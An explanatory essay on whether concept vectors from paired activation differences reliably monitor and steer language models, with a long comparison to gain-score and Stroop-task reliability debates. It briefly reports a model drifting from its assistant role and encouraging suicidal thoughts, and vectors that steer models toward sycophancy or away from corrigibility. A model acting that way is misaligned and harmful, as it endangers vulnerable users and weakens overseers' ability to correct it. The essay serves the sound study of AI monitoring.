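# The reliability of concept vectors built from paired differences and used to monitor AI models

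## What concept vectors are and what it means for one to be reliable

A concept vector is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers that researchers associate with a human idea, such as honesty, refusal or impatience. To find one, they usually run the model on texts that show the idea and matching texts that lack it, record its internal numbers for each, and take the average difference. They can then use the vector to monitor the model, by scoring how much of the idea is present in a new text, or to steer it, by adding the vector to its internal numbers while it writes. Whether the vector is good for either purpose is an old question about measurement. Psychologists argued for decades over whether to trust the difference between two noisy measurements.

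The idea that concepts correspond to directions comes from work on word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". Researchers later extended the idea to whole language models as the linear representation hypothesis. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, separates a weak version (some concepts have approximately linear directions) from a strong one (nearly all do), and considers the strong version almost certainly false. A given concept may therefore have no usable direction, but subtraction will nearly always return a vector anyway, so the vector needs checking.

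### Activations and contrast pairs

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers then update each list in turn, using information from the surrounding text. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the text. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the Meta model that Braun studied, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a vector in 4,096 dimensions.

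A contrast pair is two texts meant to differ only in whether they show the concept. One of Braun's pairs concerns "myopic reward", the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. Both texts contain the same question, which offers a choice between 100 dollars after a week (option A) and 10 dollars right now (option B). The texts differ only in the letter at the end, which is B in the positive text and A in the negative text.

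### From pairs to a vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. An earlier method had used a single pair, such as "Love" minus "Hate"; they averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. The steps are these:

1. Run the model on the positive text and record the activation at a chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. Braun used layer 13.
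2. Do the same for the negative text.
3. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one. The result is the activation difference for that pair.
4. Repeat for all n pairs and average the differences. Braun used 250 pairs.
5. If only the direction matters, divide the average by its own length.

In symbols, with aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ for the two activations of pair i, the mean-difference vector is

v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻),

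and the normalised direction is d = v / ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v.

Panickssery and colleagues explain that the texts are matched so that whatever they have in common cancels in the subtraction. In the example, the topic, the sums of money and the phrasing cancel, but the answer letter does not, because one text ends in B and the other in A. If B were always the myopic answer, the average would contain a "B rather than A" component along with any myopia. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomised which letter marked the positive answer, so that the letter differences point opposite ways in different pairs and tend to cancel in the average. Anything that differs in the same way across the pairs remains in the average, whether or not it is part of the intended concept.

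The average of the differences is also the difference of the averages. Addition can be done in any order, so

(1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ aᵢ⁻.

In a two-dimensional example with two pairs of texts, the first pair has a positive activation of (5, 3) and a negative activation of (2, 2), a difference of (3, 1). The second pair has activations of (4, 7) and (3, 4), a difference of (1, 3). The mean difference is (2, 2). Averaging each side first gives (4.5, 5) for the positives and (2.5, 3) for the negatives, and subtracting these also gives (2, 2). Swapping the negative texts between the pairs changes the individual differences to (2, −1) and (2, 5), but their mean is still (2, 2).

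Once someone has chosen the texts, pairing them does not change the vector. Pairing is useful when choosing the texts, because it ensures that the positive and negative sides cover the same questions in the same proportions. It also matters for judging how consistent the evidence is, which requires a way to compare directions.

The standard measure of agreement between differences is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ignores length and is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The properly paired differences (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a dot product of 3×1 + 1×3 = 6 and lengths of √10 each, so their cosine similarity is 0.6. The mispaired differences (2, −1) and (2, 5) have a cosine similarity of about −0.08. Both sets average to (2, 2), but the properly paired differences roughly agree,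 while the mispaired ones are almost at right angles. Braun makes the same point about real data, where the pairing affects how well the differences agree but has little effect on the vector.

A cosine of 0.4 between two directions in 4,096 dimensions is far higher than chance would produce, because two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The directions are still not closely aligned, since a cosine of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees.

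### Scoring an input and steering the model

To monitor a model with a concept vector, researchers project an activation a onto the direction d. The dot product a · d is the monitoring score. With the vector (2, 2) from above, d is about (0.71, 0.71), and a new activation of (6, 3) scores about 6.4. That score is hard to interpret without a reference point. Braun's version sets zero halfway between the two group averages and rescales so that the average negative text scores −1 and the average positive text scores +1. On that scale the new activation scores 0.75, a little below a typical positive text. Others use the cosine between the activation and the vector, which removes the effect of the activation's length.

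Panickssery and colleagues tried an early form of this, colouring each token of a response by its similarity to a vector. In a reply to a request for help hacking a friend's Instagram account, the words "I cannot help" scored positive on the refusal vector, and the phrase describing the hack scored negative. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked a score over a whole conversation. Its vector is the model's average activation in its default assistant role minus its average when playing many other characters. While Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, the score moved away from the assistant end, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Such a score would be a useful warning if it is reliable for a single conversation.

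Steering uses the vector to change the model's activations during generation. Researchers replace the activation a with a + λv, where the multiplier λ sets the strength and a negative λ pushes against the concept. Panickssery and colleagues did this at every position after the user's prompt. When they asked Llama 2 7B Chat what it thought of eating only dessert at every meal, adding a sycophancy vector with a multiplier of 2 produced enthusiastic agreement, and subtracting it produced a polite warning about sugar and fat. They also tested the 13-billion-parameter model on 50 multiple-choice questions about corrigibility (roughly, the willingness to accept correction or modification). Without steering, it gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. A multiplier of +1 raised that to 0.83, and −1 lowered it to 0.45. Many of the later problems with steering involve differences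 between questions that such averages hide. Larger multipliers also made the text worse.

### True scores, error and reliability

Psychologists have a simple model for noisy measurement, classical test theory. It splits every observed score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error.

Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, defines a person's true score as the average they would obtain over endless repetitions of the same test under identical conditions. The error is the difference between one result and that average. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* describes the definition as a convenient mathematical choice. Despite its name, the true score is not guaranteed to equal the amount of intelligence, anxiety or anything else that the test's author meant to measure.

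Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that is variance in true scores. Suppose four texts have these monitoring scores:

| Text | True score | Error | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| C | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| D | 8 | +1 | 9 |

The true scores have a variance of 5 and the errors a variance of 1. The observed scores have a variance of 6, so reliability is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the errors stay the same but the true scores move closer together, to 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, the variance of the true scores falls to 1.25 and reliability falls to 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56. The observed scores become 4.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 7.5, so text A scores higher than text B even though its true score is lower. The instrument is as noisy as before, but reliability is lower because the texts are more alike.

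A measure's reliability depends on the population it is used on. *We need to talk about reliability* (Matheson, 2019) gives the example of a bathroom scale, which will always show that a brick outweighs a feather but may be useless for detecting small differences between bricks from the same factory. The warning applies to concept vectors because researchers tend to test them on texts written to be extreme. Matheson also reports a common rule of thumb from psychometrics that reliability should be at least 0.7 for basic research and at least 0.9 where important decisions depend on the score. A monitor that flags individual conversations seems closer to the second case.

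These definitions need adapting for language models, because a model that processes the same text twice computes the same activation, up to rounding. The natural way to repeat the measurement of a vector is to build it again from a fresh sample of contrast pairs of the same kind. The counterpart of the true score is then the direction the vector would converge to with unlimited pairs. For a monitoring score, repetition might mean rewording the same input or scoring it with a second vector built from new pairs. Subtraction is a further complication, because a difference carries the errors of both measurements and loses any true variance they share. The psychologists' dispute began with this problem.

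### Why a repeatable measure can still be wrong

Validity is separate from reliability. *Application of validity theory and methodology to patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)* quotes the 2014 edition of the American *Standards* for testing, which defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. By that definition, whether a concept vector is valid depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. For example, it may be valid for detecting deception in stories but not in computer code.

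The methodologists Edward Carmines and Richard Zeller, cited in *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation*, imagined a yardstick that is really 40 inches long. Its readings are consistent but too low, though they still rank people correctly by height. Concept vectors can fail more badly, by consistently measuring the wrong thing. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) reports a "sentiment" direction for texts in Yoruba, a West African language, that looked highly repeatable because directions from separate halves of the data had an average cosine similarity of 0.943. But the same direction had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length, so it was mostly measuring how long the sentences were.

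Shared errors can also make repeatability misleading. Groh shows that when errors on two occasions correlate, the correlation between the two sets of scores overstates reliability. If half the variance in scores is error and the errors correlate at 0.6, the scores correlate at 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, which test users conventionally call good, although the reliability is only 0.5. Contrast pairs from a single author or text generator can cause the same problem, because that source's habits affect both halves of the data.

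### Three questions about one vector

When someone calls a concept vector reliable, they may have any of three things in mind.

A concept vector is reliable in one sense if new contrast pairs would give the same direction. The usual test is split-half agreement, which divides the pairs into two groups, builds a vector from each, and takes the cosine similarity between the two vectors. This kind of reliability concerns only the vector itself, before anyone uses it.

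A monitoring score, the number that one input receives, is reliable if it ranks inputs consistently. Reliability in the psychologists' sense applies most directly here. An easy test is whether the score separates texts that display a concept from texts that display its opposite. Ranking a thousand ordinary conversations by how much deception they contain is much harder.

One aspect of a vector's reliability is whether steering with it has the same effect on each input. Two vectors might both raise a behaviour by one unit on average, even if one adds one unit on every input while the other adds three units on half the inputs and subtracts one on the rest. Tan and colleagues found that steering effects vary a great deal from input to input, and that on some inputs steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

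A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts from machine-written stories, contrasting each concept with an opposite. Vectors built from only eight stories per side classified new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a random story showing the concept scores above a random story showing the opposite. Yet two vectors built from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. A vector can be wrong in many of its thousands of dimensions and still keep enough of the component that separates the two groups. The direction became stable with far more stories, and vectors built from separate halves of the full set of 1,000 per side had a cosine similarity above 0.99. That answers the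 first question for those stories, but it doesn't show how the scores order less clear-cut texts.

How well a vector works for steering can also differ from how well it works for monitoring. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares directions across 11 tasks and reports that those learned by fine-tuning (further training of the model) steer well but are less dependable for detecting concepts. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found that mean-difference vectors for mathematical concepts steer only within a narrow range of strengths, and only in texts where the concept is already relevant. Yet the same vectors reflect how far apart the concepts lie in a graph of which concepts include which, and steering tests alone would not have revealed this.

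## The dispute over gain scores in educational testing

A gain score is a student's test score after a course minus their score before it. Educational researchers have used gain scores to compare teaching methods, find which kinds of students learn fastest, and choose individuals for extra help. Statisticians have warned since at least the 1950s that subtracting one score from another can make the result much less reliable than the original scores. Others have replied that these warnings are exaggerated.

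An activation difference has the same form as a gain score. Each contrast pair corresponds to a student, the activation for the negative text to the test before the course (the pretest), and the activation for the positive text to the test after it (the posttest). Because an activation has thousands of numbers rather than a single score, the algebra below applies to one dimension at a time or to projections onto a single direction.

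### How subtraction affects reliability

Call the pretest score X, the posttest score Y and the gain D = Y − X. The observed gain is the true gain plus the difference between the two tests' errors, and its reliability is the variance of the true gains divided by the variance of the observed gains. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If σx and σy are the standard deviations of the two tests (the square roots of their variances) and rxy is the correlation between the observed scores, the observed gains have a variance of σx² + σy² − 2rxyσxσy.
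2. Reliability is the true share of the variance. If the tests have reliabilities rxx and ryy, their true scores therefore have variances of rxxσx² and ryyσy².
3. Assume that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. All the covariance between the tests then comes from the true scores, so the true scores also have a covariance of rxyσxσy.
4. The true gains therefore have a variance of rxxσx² + ryyσy² − 2rxyσxσy. Dividing this by the variance of the observed gains gives the reliability.

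rdd = (rxxσx² + ryyσy² − 2rxyσxσy) / (σx² + σy² − 2rxyσxσy)

If the two tests have equal variances, the variances drop out:

rdd = ((rxx + ryy)/2 − rxy) / (1 − rxy)

Suppose the tests before and after a course each have a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.8, and their scores correlate at 0.6. Each test then has 80 units of true variance and 20 units of error variance. Subtracting the first score from the second removes 120 of the combined 160 units of true variance, because most students who were strong before the course are still strong after it, but it removes none of the combined 40 units of error variance. The gains therefore have 40 units of true variance and 40 of error variance, which gives them a reliability of only 0.5.

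The stronger the correlation between the tests, the worse the result. With both reliabilities still at 0.8, the formula gives:

| Correlation between pretest and posttest | Reliability of the gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0 |

Measurement error also weakens the correlation that goes into the formula. If the true scores correlate at rtt, the observed scores correlate at rxy = rtt × √(rxx × ryy). For example, if two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their true scores correlate at 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the reliability of the gain is (0.9 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. More than half the variance in the gains is error, although each test meets the 0.9 threshold that Matheson reports for important decisions. Both tests would need a reliability of about 0.96 for the gain to reach a reliability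 of 0.7.

### What Cronbach and Furby concluded

The best-known attack on gain scores is Cronbach and Furby's *How We Should Measure "Change"* (1970). They gave formulas for the reliability of a difference, but their main objection was that a raw gain depends systematically on the error in the pretest, not that its reliability is low.

A student whose true score is 60 both before and after a course might have a bad day at the pretest and score 50, then score 60 at the posttest. The apparent gain of 10 points comes entirely from the pretest error of −10. In a group taking a test with a reliability of 0.8, error accounts on average for about a fifth of the distance between a student's score and the group average. Students who score 10 points below average on the pretest therefore have an average error of about −2, which makes their gains about 2 points too high on average, while the gains of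 students who score 10 points above average are about 2 points too low. Cronbach and Furby called this a spurious advantage for people with low pretest scores.

They went on to consider four uses of gain scores and recommended something else for each:

| Purpose | Cronbach and Furby's advice |
|---|---|
| Comparing the effects of treatments | Compare posttest scores, using the pretest to adjust for earlier differences |
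| Finding out what kinds of people learn fastest | Relate posttest scores to true pretest scores and other characteristics, correcting the correlations for error instead of estimating each person's true score |
| Picking out individuals for special treatment | Look for people whose estimated true posttest score is far from what their earlier data predict |
| Defining a psychological concept by a difference | Analyse the two scores separately, or let data decide how to weight them |

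They said that some kind of gain score served only one of these purposes well, apparently the selection of individuals. Even there, they rejected the raw gain in favour of an estimated residual, the part of the true posttest score that earlier data do not predict. They ended by saying that people who ask about gain scores "would ordinarily be better advised to frame their questions in other ways."

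That conclusion is milder than its reputation. Weiss and Von Minden (2011), in *Measuring Individual Growth With Conventional and Adaptive Tests*, wrote that Cronbach and Furby had proposed a moratorium on attempts to measure change, but much of the 1970 paper presents better ways to estimate true change. In *The Clinical Use of Difference Scores*, the personality psychologist Raymond Cattell (1982) described the practical effect of Cronbach and Furby's doubts, writing that even thesis committees had come to deplore difference scores and that a committee in Washington had rejected a colleague's research proposal in 1981 by repeating the old criticism.

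Cronbach and Furby wrote that when a researcher wants to know how much a single group changed, the best available estimate of the average true gain is the difference between the two sample means. Estimating each person's true gain and then averaging would give the same number. A mean-difference vector is this kind of average, so their objections to individual gain scores do not automatically apply to it.

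Cronbach and Furby also questioned whether a difference score measures the concept it is named for. Some psychologists had defined self-satisfaction as the difference between people's ratings of themselves and of their ideal selves. Cronbach and Furby saw little reason to assume that subtracting one rating from the other, with equal weight on each, would capture the concept, and they placed a considerable burden of proof on anyone who claimed it did. The same burden falls on someone who subtracts activations for dishonest texts from activations for honest ones and claims that the result represents honesty.

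Even when the same test is used twice, the two scores may measure different abilities. Cronbach and Furby discussed studies of people practising a psychomotor task, which requires coordinated movement. Scores in the first few trials tended to correlate with cognitive ability, perhaps because brighter people understood the instructions sooner, but the correlation became small in later trials. Cronbach and Furby inferred that cognitive ability must have correlated negatively with improvement from the early trials to the later ones. They suggested that slower people were still working out instructions that brighter people had already understood. A researcher who looked only at those gains might conclude that low cognitive ability helps people learn.

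### The defence of gain scores

A common criticism of gain scores is that they are inherently unreliable. Rogosa and Willett argued against this in a 1983 paper. Willett describes the paper in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* as using algebra and a worked example to dispute the myth that difference scores are "always unreliable". Yet *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep*, a meta-analysis of memory experiments, cites the 1983 paper to support the statement that difference scores are notoriously unreliable.

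The algebra is easiest to follow when the formula is in terms of the gains themselves:

rdd = variance of true gains / (variance of true gains + error variance of the gains).

In the earlier example, each test had an error variance of 20, so the gains had an error variance of 40. Suppose four groups of students take these same two tests, and the groups differ only in how much their true gains vary:

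| Variance of true gains | Error variance of the gains | Reliability of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 40 | 0.80 |

Every student truly gains the same amount in the top row, while in the bottom row some students learn a great deal and others learn little. The tests are equally noisy in every row. A high correlation between pretest and posttest often lowers the reliability of gains because, when the two tests also have similar variances, it means most students changed by similar amounts.

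Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, argued that reliability is a property of scores in a particular population, not of the test itself, a point Matheson's bathroom scale illustrates. They also noted that few people had measured the reliability of gains. Critics had mostly applied the formula to values they chose themselves.

The reliability of gain scores depends on the population being compared. *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data* (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2026) analysed a 25-item questionnaire that 1,517 students completed before and after a statewide programme. The students belonged to 89 groups, each with its own teacher, in 32 school districts. Gains were most reliable for comparing students and least reliable for comparing districts. The variance estimates imply a reliability of about 0.38 for a district's average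 gain. Districts differed little in true gain, and each district's average depended on which teachers and students happened to take part. Leaving teachers or students out of the analysis made the districts' gains look more reliable than they were. Researchers could make a similar mistake with contrast pairs if many pairs come from the same few templates and they treat them all as independent.

#### Why equal variances are the least favourable case

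Williams and Zimmerman's second criticism concerned the simplified formula. Textbook authors often assumed that the pretest and posttest had equal variances, then printed tables of low reliabilities. Williams and Zimmerman pointed out that the variances often differ in practice. For example, most students may score near the bottom before a course on an unfamiliar subject, and their scores may spread out afterward.

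To see why this matters, let both tests have the same reliability, r. The general formula then becomes

rdd = 1 − (1 − r) × k/(k − 2rxy), where k = σx/σy + σy/σx.

The quantity k is smallest, at 2, when the standard deviations are equal. If the tests correlate positively, the fraction k/(k − 2rxy) shrinks as k grows, so the reliability of the gain rises. With r = 0.8 and rxy = 0.6, the reliability is 0.50 when the standard deviations are equal, 0.62 when one is twice the other, and 0.72 when one is four times the other. When the tests differ in reliability, the ratio of standard deviations that gives the least reliable gain is no longer 1.

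When posttest scores have four times the standard deviation of pretest scores, however, subtracting the pretest changes very little. In the last example, the gain correlates at 0.97 with the posttest alone, so it is reliable mainly because it is nearly the same as the posttest score. Williams and Zimmerman also showed that gains could correlate at 0.65 with an outside criterion when the pretest had a fifth of the posttest's standard deviation. In that example, the posttest alone correlated with the criterion at 0.7, so Cronbach and Furby's advice to use the posttest would have worked slightly better.

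Researchers also disagreed about whether to equalise the variances. Cattell recommended keeping them equal, if necessary by converting each set of scores to standard scores, which have a standard deviation of 1. He worried that large differences in spread would let stable traits affect what should be a measure of change. Williams and Zimmerman warned that the conversion forces the ratio of the standard deviations to 1 and so lowers the estimated reliability. Both effects are real, but higher reliability is of little use for measuring change if it comes from stable differences between people.

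#### Why the observed correlation cannot stay fixed

Williams and Zimmerman also faulted textbook tables for varying the reliability of the tests while holding the observed correlation between them constant. A noisier test correlates less with other tests, so in practice the observed correlation falls when reliability does.

Suppose both tests have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores correlate at 0.6. The gains then have a reliability of 0.75. If more noise lowers the reliability of both tests to 0.7, the reliability of the gains falls to 0.44. The noise doesn't change the correlation between the true scores, which is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, but it lowers the observed correlation to about 0.47. Leaving the observed correlation at 0.6 would wrongly give the gains a reliability of 0.25.

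Holding the observed correlation fixed can produce impossible results. If the reliabilities fell to 0.5 and the correlation stayed at 0.6, the formula would give a reliability of −0.25. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 cannot correlate at 0.6 unless their errors are correlated.

Better tests make gain scores more reliable by reducing error, but they also raise the observed correlation between the two tests, which makes gain scores less reliable. The first effect is larger. In an example from Williams and Zimmerman, the true scores correlate at 0.2, and raising the reliability of both tests from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the gains from about 0.25 to 0.70.

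#### What remains of the disagreement

Williams and Zimmerman conceded that many gain scores are unreliable, but denied that a difference must be unreliable because it is a difference. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, agrees that difference scores are not mathematically bound to be unreliable, but argues that careful evaluators tend to create the conditions in which they are least reliable. They give a stable test twice, close together, to people whose true changes are modest, so the two scores correlate highly. The example with two excellent tests and a reliability of 0.47 fits that description. It is hard to tell how typical the example is because, according to Mohiyeddini, most published studies using difference scores report neither the reliabilities of the two scores nor the correlation between them.

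Williams and Zimmerman's defence is also a stronger reply to the textbooks than to Cronbach and Furby. They list Cronbach and Furby among those who relied on simplified formulas, but the 1970 paper kept separate variances for the two tests. Its objection about pretest error holds even when gains are reliable enough to be useful. That objection is compatible with Willett's description of the difference score as an unbiased measure of individual growth, which Williams and Zimmerman quote. If one student could take both tests endlessly, the average observed gain would equal the student's true gain. But if a teacher selects the students with the lowest pretest scores, that group will include more than its share of students who scored low by chance, and their observed gains will be too high on average.

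### When errors cancel

The derivation above assumed that the error in the pretest was unrelated to the error in the posttest. Cronbach and Furby relaxed this assumption, building on a 1967 paper by Julian Stanley. They called two scores "linked" if, for instance, both came from the same sitting or the same observer. A generous observer might give a child two extra points on each of two scales, and these errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

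Linkage requires two different correlations. The *independent* correlation is the one between scores from separate sittings or observers, and it reflects only what the true scores share. The *linked* correlation also includes the shared errors. The variance of the true gains depends on the independent correlation, but the variance of the observed gains depends on the linked one, because linked scores are what the researcher subtracted. With equal variances, the formula becomes

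rdd = ((rxx + ryy)/2 − independent rxy) / (1 − linked rxy).

Suppose two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and would correlate at 0.6 if measured independently. Without linkage, the reliability of the difference is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.50, as before. If linkage raises the observed correlation to 0.7, the reliability rises to (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.67. If each test has a variance of 100, the true differences have a variance of 40 in both cases, but the linked errors have a covariance of 10, which reduces the error variance of the difference from 40 to 20.

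A researcher who overlooked the correlation between errors and used 0.7 in both the numerator and the denominator would get (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 0.33, half the correct value. Williams and Zimmerman considered positively correlated errors likely when two tests are close together in time, and gave this as another reason to think that critics had underestimated the reliability of gains.

Linked errors can also make a difference score less reliable. Cronbach and Furby gave the example of reading speed and comprehension measured on the same passage. A reader who happens to rush will probably score too high on speed and too low on comprehension, so subtracting one score from the other adds the errors together. If this lowered the linked correlation to 0.5 in the example above, the reliability would be 0.40.

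The two texts in a contrast pair are linked measurements, because researchers match them so that what they share cancels in the difference. Less cancels when the texts are mismatched, which is why the individual differences in the earlier two-dimensional example varied much more after the negative texts were swapped.

Subtraction cancels only the errors that both sides of a pair share. Anything that recurs across pairs as a difference between the two sides, such as the difference in sentence length behind the Yoruba sentiment direction, remains after subtraction and can make split halves agree even when the direction is wrong.

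### Does reliability measure precision?

In *Is reliability obsolete?*, a commentary on Williams and Zimmerman's paper, the psychologist Linda Collins (1996) questioned whether the traditional idea of reliability was relevant to measuring change at all. She asked why the reliability of gain scores should matter if it does not indicate how precisely they measure change.

Collins gave the example of a perfect instrument used to measure a group of people who all changed by the same amount. Every observed gain was exactly right, but Collins concluded that the gains had zero reliability because the true gains did not vary.

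Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, accepted the main point but corrected a detail. If true gains do not vary and there is no measurement error, the formula gives 0/0, so reliability is undefined. If the instrument has even a tiny error, all the variance in the observed gains is error, and reliability is exactly zero. Two sets of such gains would have a correlation of zero, even if each were accurate to many decimal places.

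They added that the problem is not specific to gain scores. Suppose six people each have a true score of 100 on a test, with errors of around a ten-billionth of a point. The test's reliability for these people is zero, although hardly anyone would call it imprecise. Williams and Zimmerman took this as evidence that classical test theory had never given reliability a satisfactory mathematical definition. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on psychophysiological measurement, applies the same reasoning to current research and says that a very low reliability for a difference score may mean only that people changed by the same amount, or hardly changed.

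Mellenbergh (1999), in *A note on simple gain score precision*, kept both ideas by separating reliability from a quantity that statisticians call *information*. Reliability depends on the population, and researchers should not correlate gains with other variables in a population where it is low. Information depends on the individual person, and when it is low, no one can state that person's gain precisely.

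In all four groups of students in the earlier table, gains have an error variance of 40, or a standard error of about 6.3 points. A student in any group with an observed gain of 20 has almost certainly learned something, since 20 is more than three standard errors above zero. But in the group where everyone's true gain is the same, a gain of 20 is no evidence that the student learned more than anyone else.

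People who build concept vectors hope for something like Collins's example. If every contrast pair gave the same activation difference apart from a little noise, the classical reliability of those differences would be close to zero, but their average would be an excellent estimate of the limiting direction. Low reliability among the individual differences is therefore no reason to reject the vector. Monitoring has a stricter requirement, because a monitor can only distinguish between inputs if their true scores differ by enough to stand out from the error.

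## Why the Stroop task measures groups well and individuals badly

Collins imagined a group of people who all changed by the same amount. Some real tests in experimental psychology come close to this, and the best known is the Stroop task. A person sees the name of a colour and must name the colour of the letters while ignoring the word. People take longer when the word "red" appears in blue than when the word "blue" does. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) note in *The reliability paradox* that every attempt to reproduce this effect succeeded in Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories. But they found that the size of a person's delay only moderately predicts the same person's delay three weeks later.

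### How the tasks produce a score

In their version of the Stroop task, students pressed one of four keys to report whether a word was shown in red, blue, green or yellow. The word named its own colour on congruent trials and a different colour on incongruent trials. The students also did the flanker task, reporting whether a central arrow pointed left or right. The arrows above and below it pointed the same way on congruent trials and the opposite way on incongruent trials.

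The main score in both tasks is a difference:

reaction-time cost = mean time on incongruent trials − mean time on congruent trials.

A student who averages 700 milliseconds (ms) on incongruent trials and 620 ms on congruent trials has a Stroop effect of 80 ms. Someone with slow fingers is slow on both kinds of trial, so the subtraction should remove general speed and leave the effect of the conflicting information. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) trace this reasoning to Donders's subtractive method, in which the experimenter builds two conditions that differ only in the process of interest. Building concept vectors from contrast pairs relies on the same reasoning.

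### What happened when students came back

Hedge and colleagues ran both tasks in two studies, of 50 and 62 undergraduates. Each student attended two 90-minute sessions about three weeks apart and completed 240 trials of each type per task in each session. After exclusions, between 47 and 57 students remained for each task. The reliability figures below are intraclass correlations, a standard measure of reliability across repeated sessions. The typical error is the standard deviation of the error in one student's score.

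| Measure | Reliability, Study 1 | Reliability, Study 2 | Typical error, Study 1 | Typical error, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker, congruent time | 0.74 | 0.69 | 24 ms | 20 ms |
| Flanker, incongruent time | 0.66 | 0.62 | 32 ms | 28 ms |
| Flanker, cost | 0.40 | 0.57 | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| Stroop, congruent time | 0.77 | 0.72 | 33 ms | 31 ms |
| Stroop, incongruent time | 0.67 | 0.70 | 42 ms | 33 ms |
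| Stroop, cost | 0.60 | 0.66 | 21 ms | 24 ms |

The costs are less reliable than the times they are calculated from, as expected from the formula for gain scores, but they also contain less error. If the errors in the two flanker times had been independent in Study 1, the cost would have had a typical error of √(24² + 32²) = 40 ms. The actual figure was 15 ms, so most of the error must have been shared by the two times and cancelled in the subtraction. For example, a student who was tired in one session would have been slow on both kinds of trial.

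But the subtraction removed an even larger share of the true variance. Leaving aside changes in the whole group's speed between sessions, the Study 1 figures imply that students' true flanker times had a standard deviation of about 40 ms on congruent trials and 45 ms on incongruent ones, while their true costs had a standard deviation of only about 12 ms. Subtraction therefore cancelled roughly 86% of the error variance and 96% of the true variance. The remaining spread between students was about 12 ms, smaller than the typical measurement error of 15 ms.

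The same students also filled in a questionnaire about impulsivity, and its five scales had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.89, which suggests that the tasks' low reliability wasn't due to the students being too alike. Hedge and colleagues also compared scores from different parts of a single session. Most of the key measures still had mediocre reliability, so real changes in the students' ability to handle conflict over the three weeks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, a later paper, *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, reports that the Stroop cost had an average reliability of 0.82 between halves of the same session but only 0.43 between sessions, so some of the instability there probably came from real changes in the people.

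The most extreme result came from a third study, which showed 40 students large letters made up of small ones. People usually recognise the large letter faster. This advantage was about the same size in every session, but its estimated reliability was zero. But differences in error rates were sometimes more reliable. In Study 2, the difference in flanker error rates between incongruent and congruent trials had a reliability of 0.72, higher than that of the errors on either kind of trial. Students made so few mistakes on congruent trials that the difference was mostly a count of mistakes on incongruent ones. Williams and Zimmerman described this case, in which the two scores have unequal variances.

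### Why a dependable effect leaves little to rank

Clark, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science*, observe that almost anyone who takes the Stroop task will show the effect. This limits how much people can differ. If the average slowdown on conflicting trials is 60 ms and people's true slowdowns follow a bell curve, the standard deviation cannot be much more than 30 ms, because otherwise a noticeable number of people would be faster on those trials.

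Individual reaction times vary far more than this. Rouder and colleagues analysed 24 tasks of this type and found that the noise from trial to trial was about eight times as large as the variation between people. With noise of that size (in standard deviations) and L trials of each type, the error variance of a person's cost is 2 × 8²/L, or 128/L, times the true variance. The reliability of the cost is therefore

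1 / (1 + 128/L).

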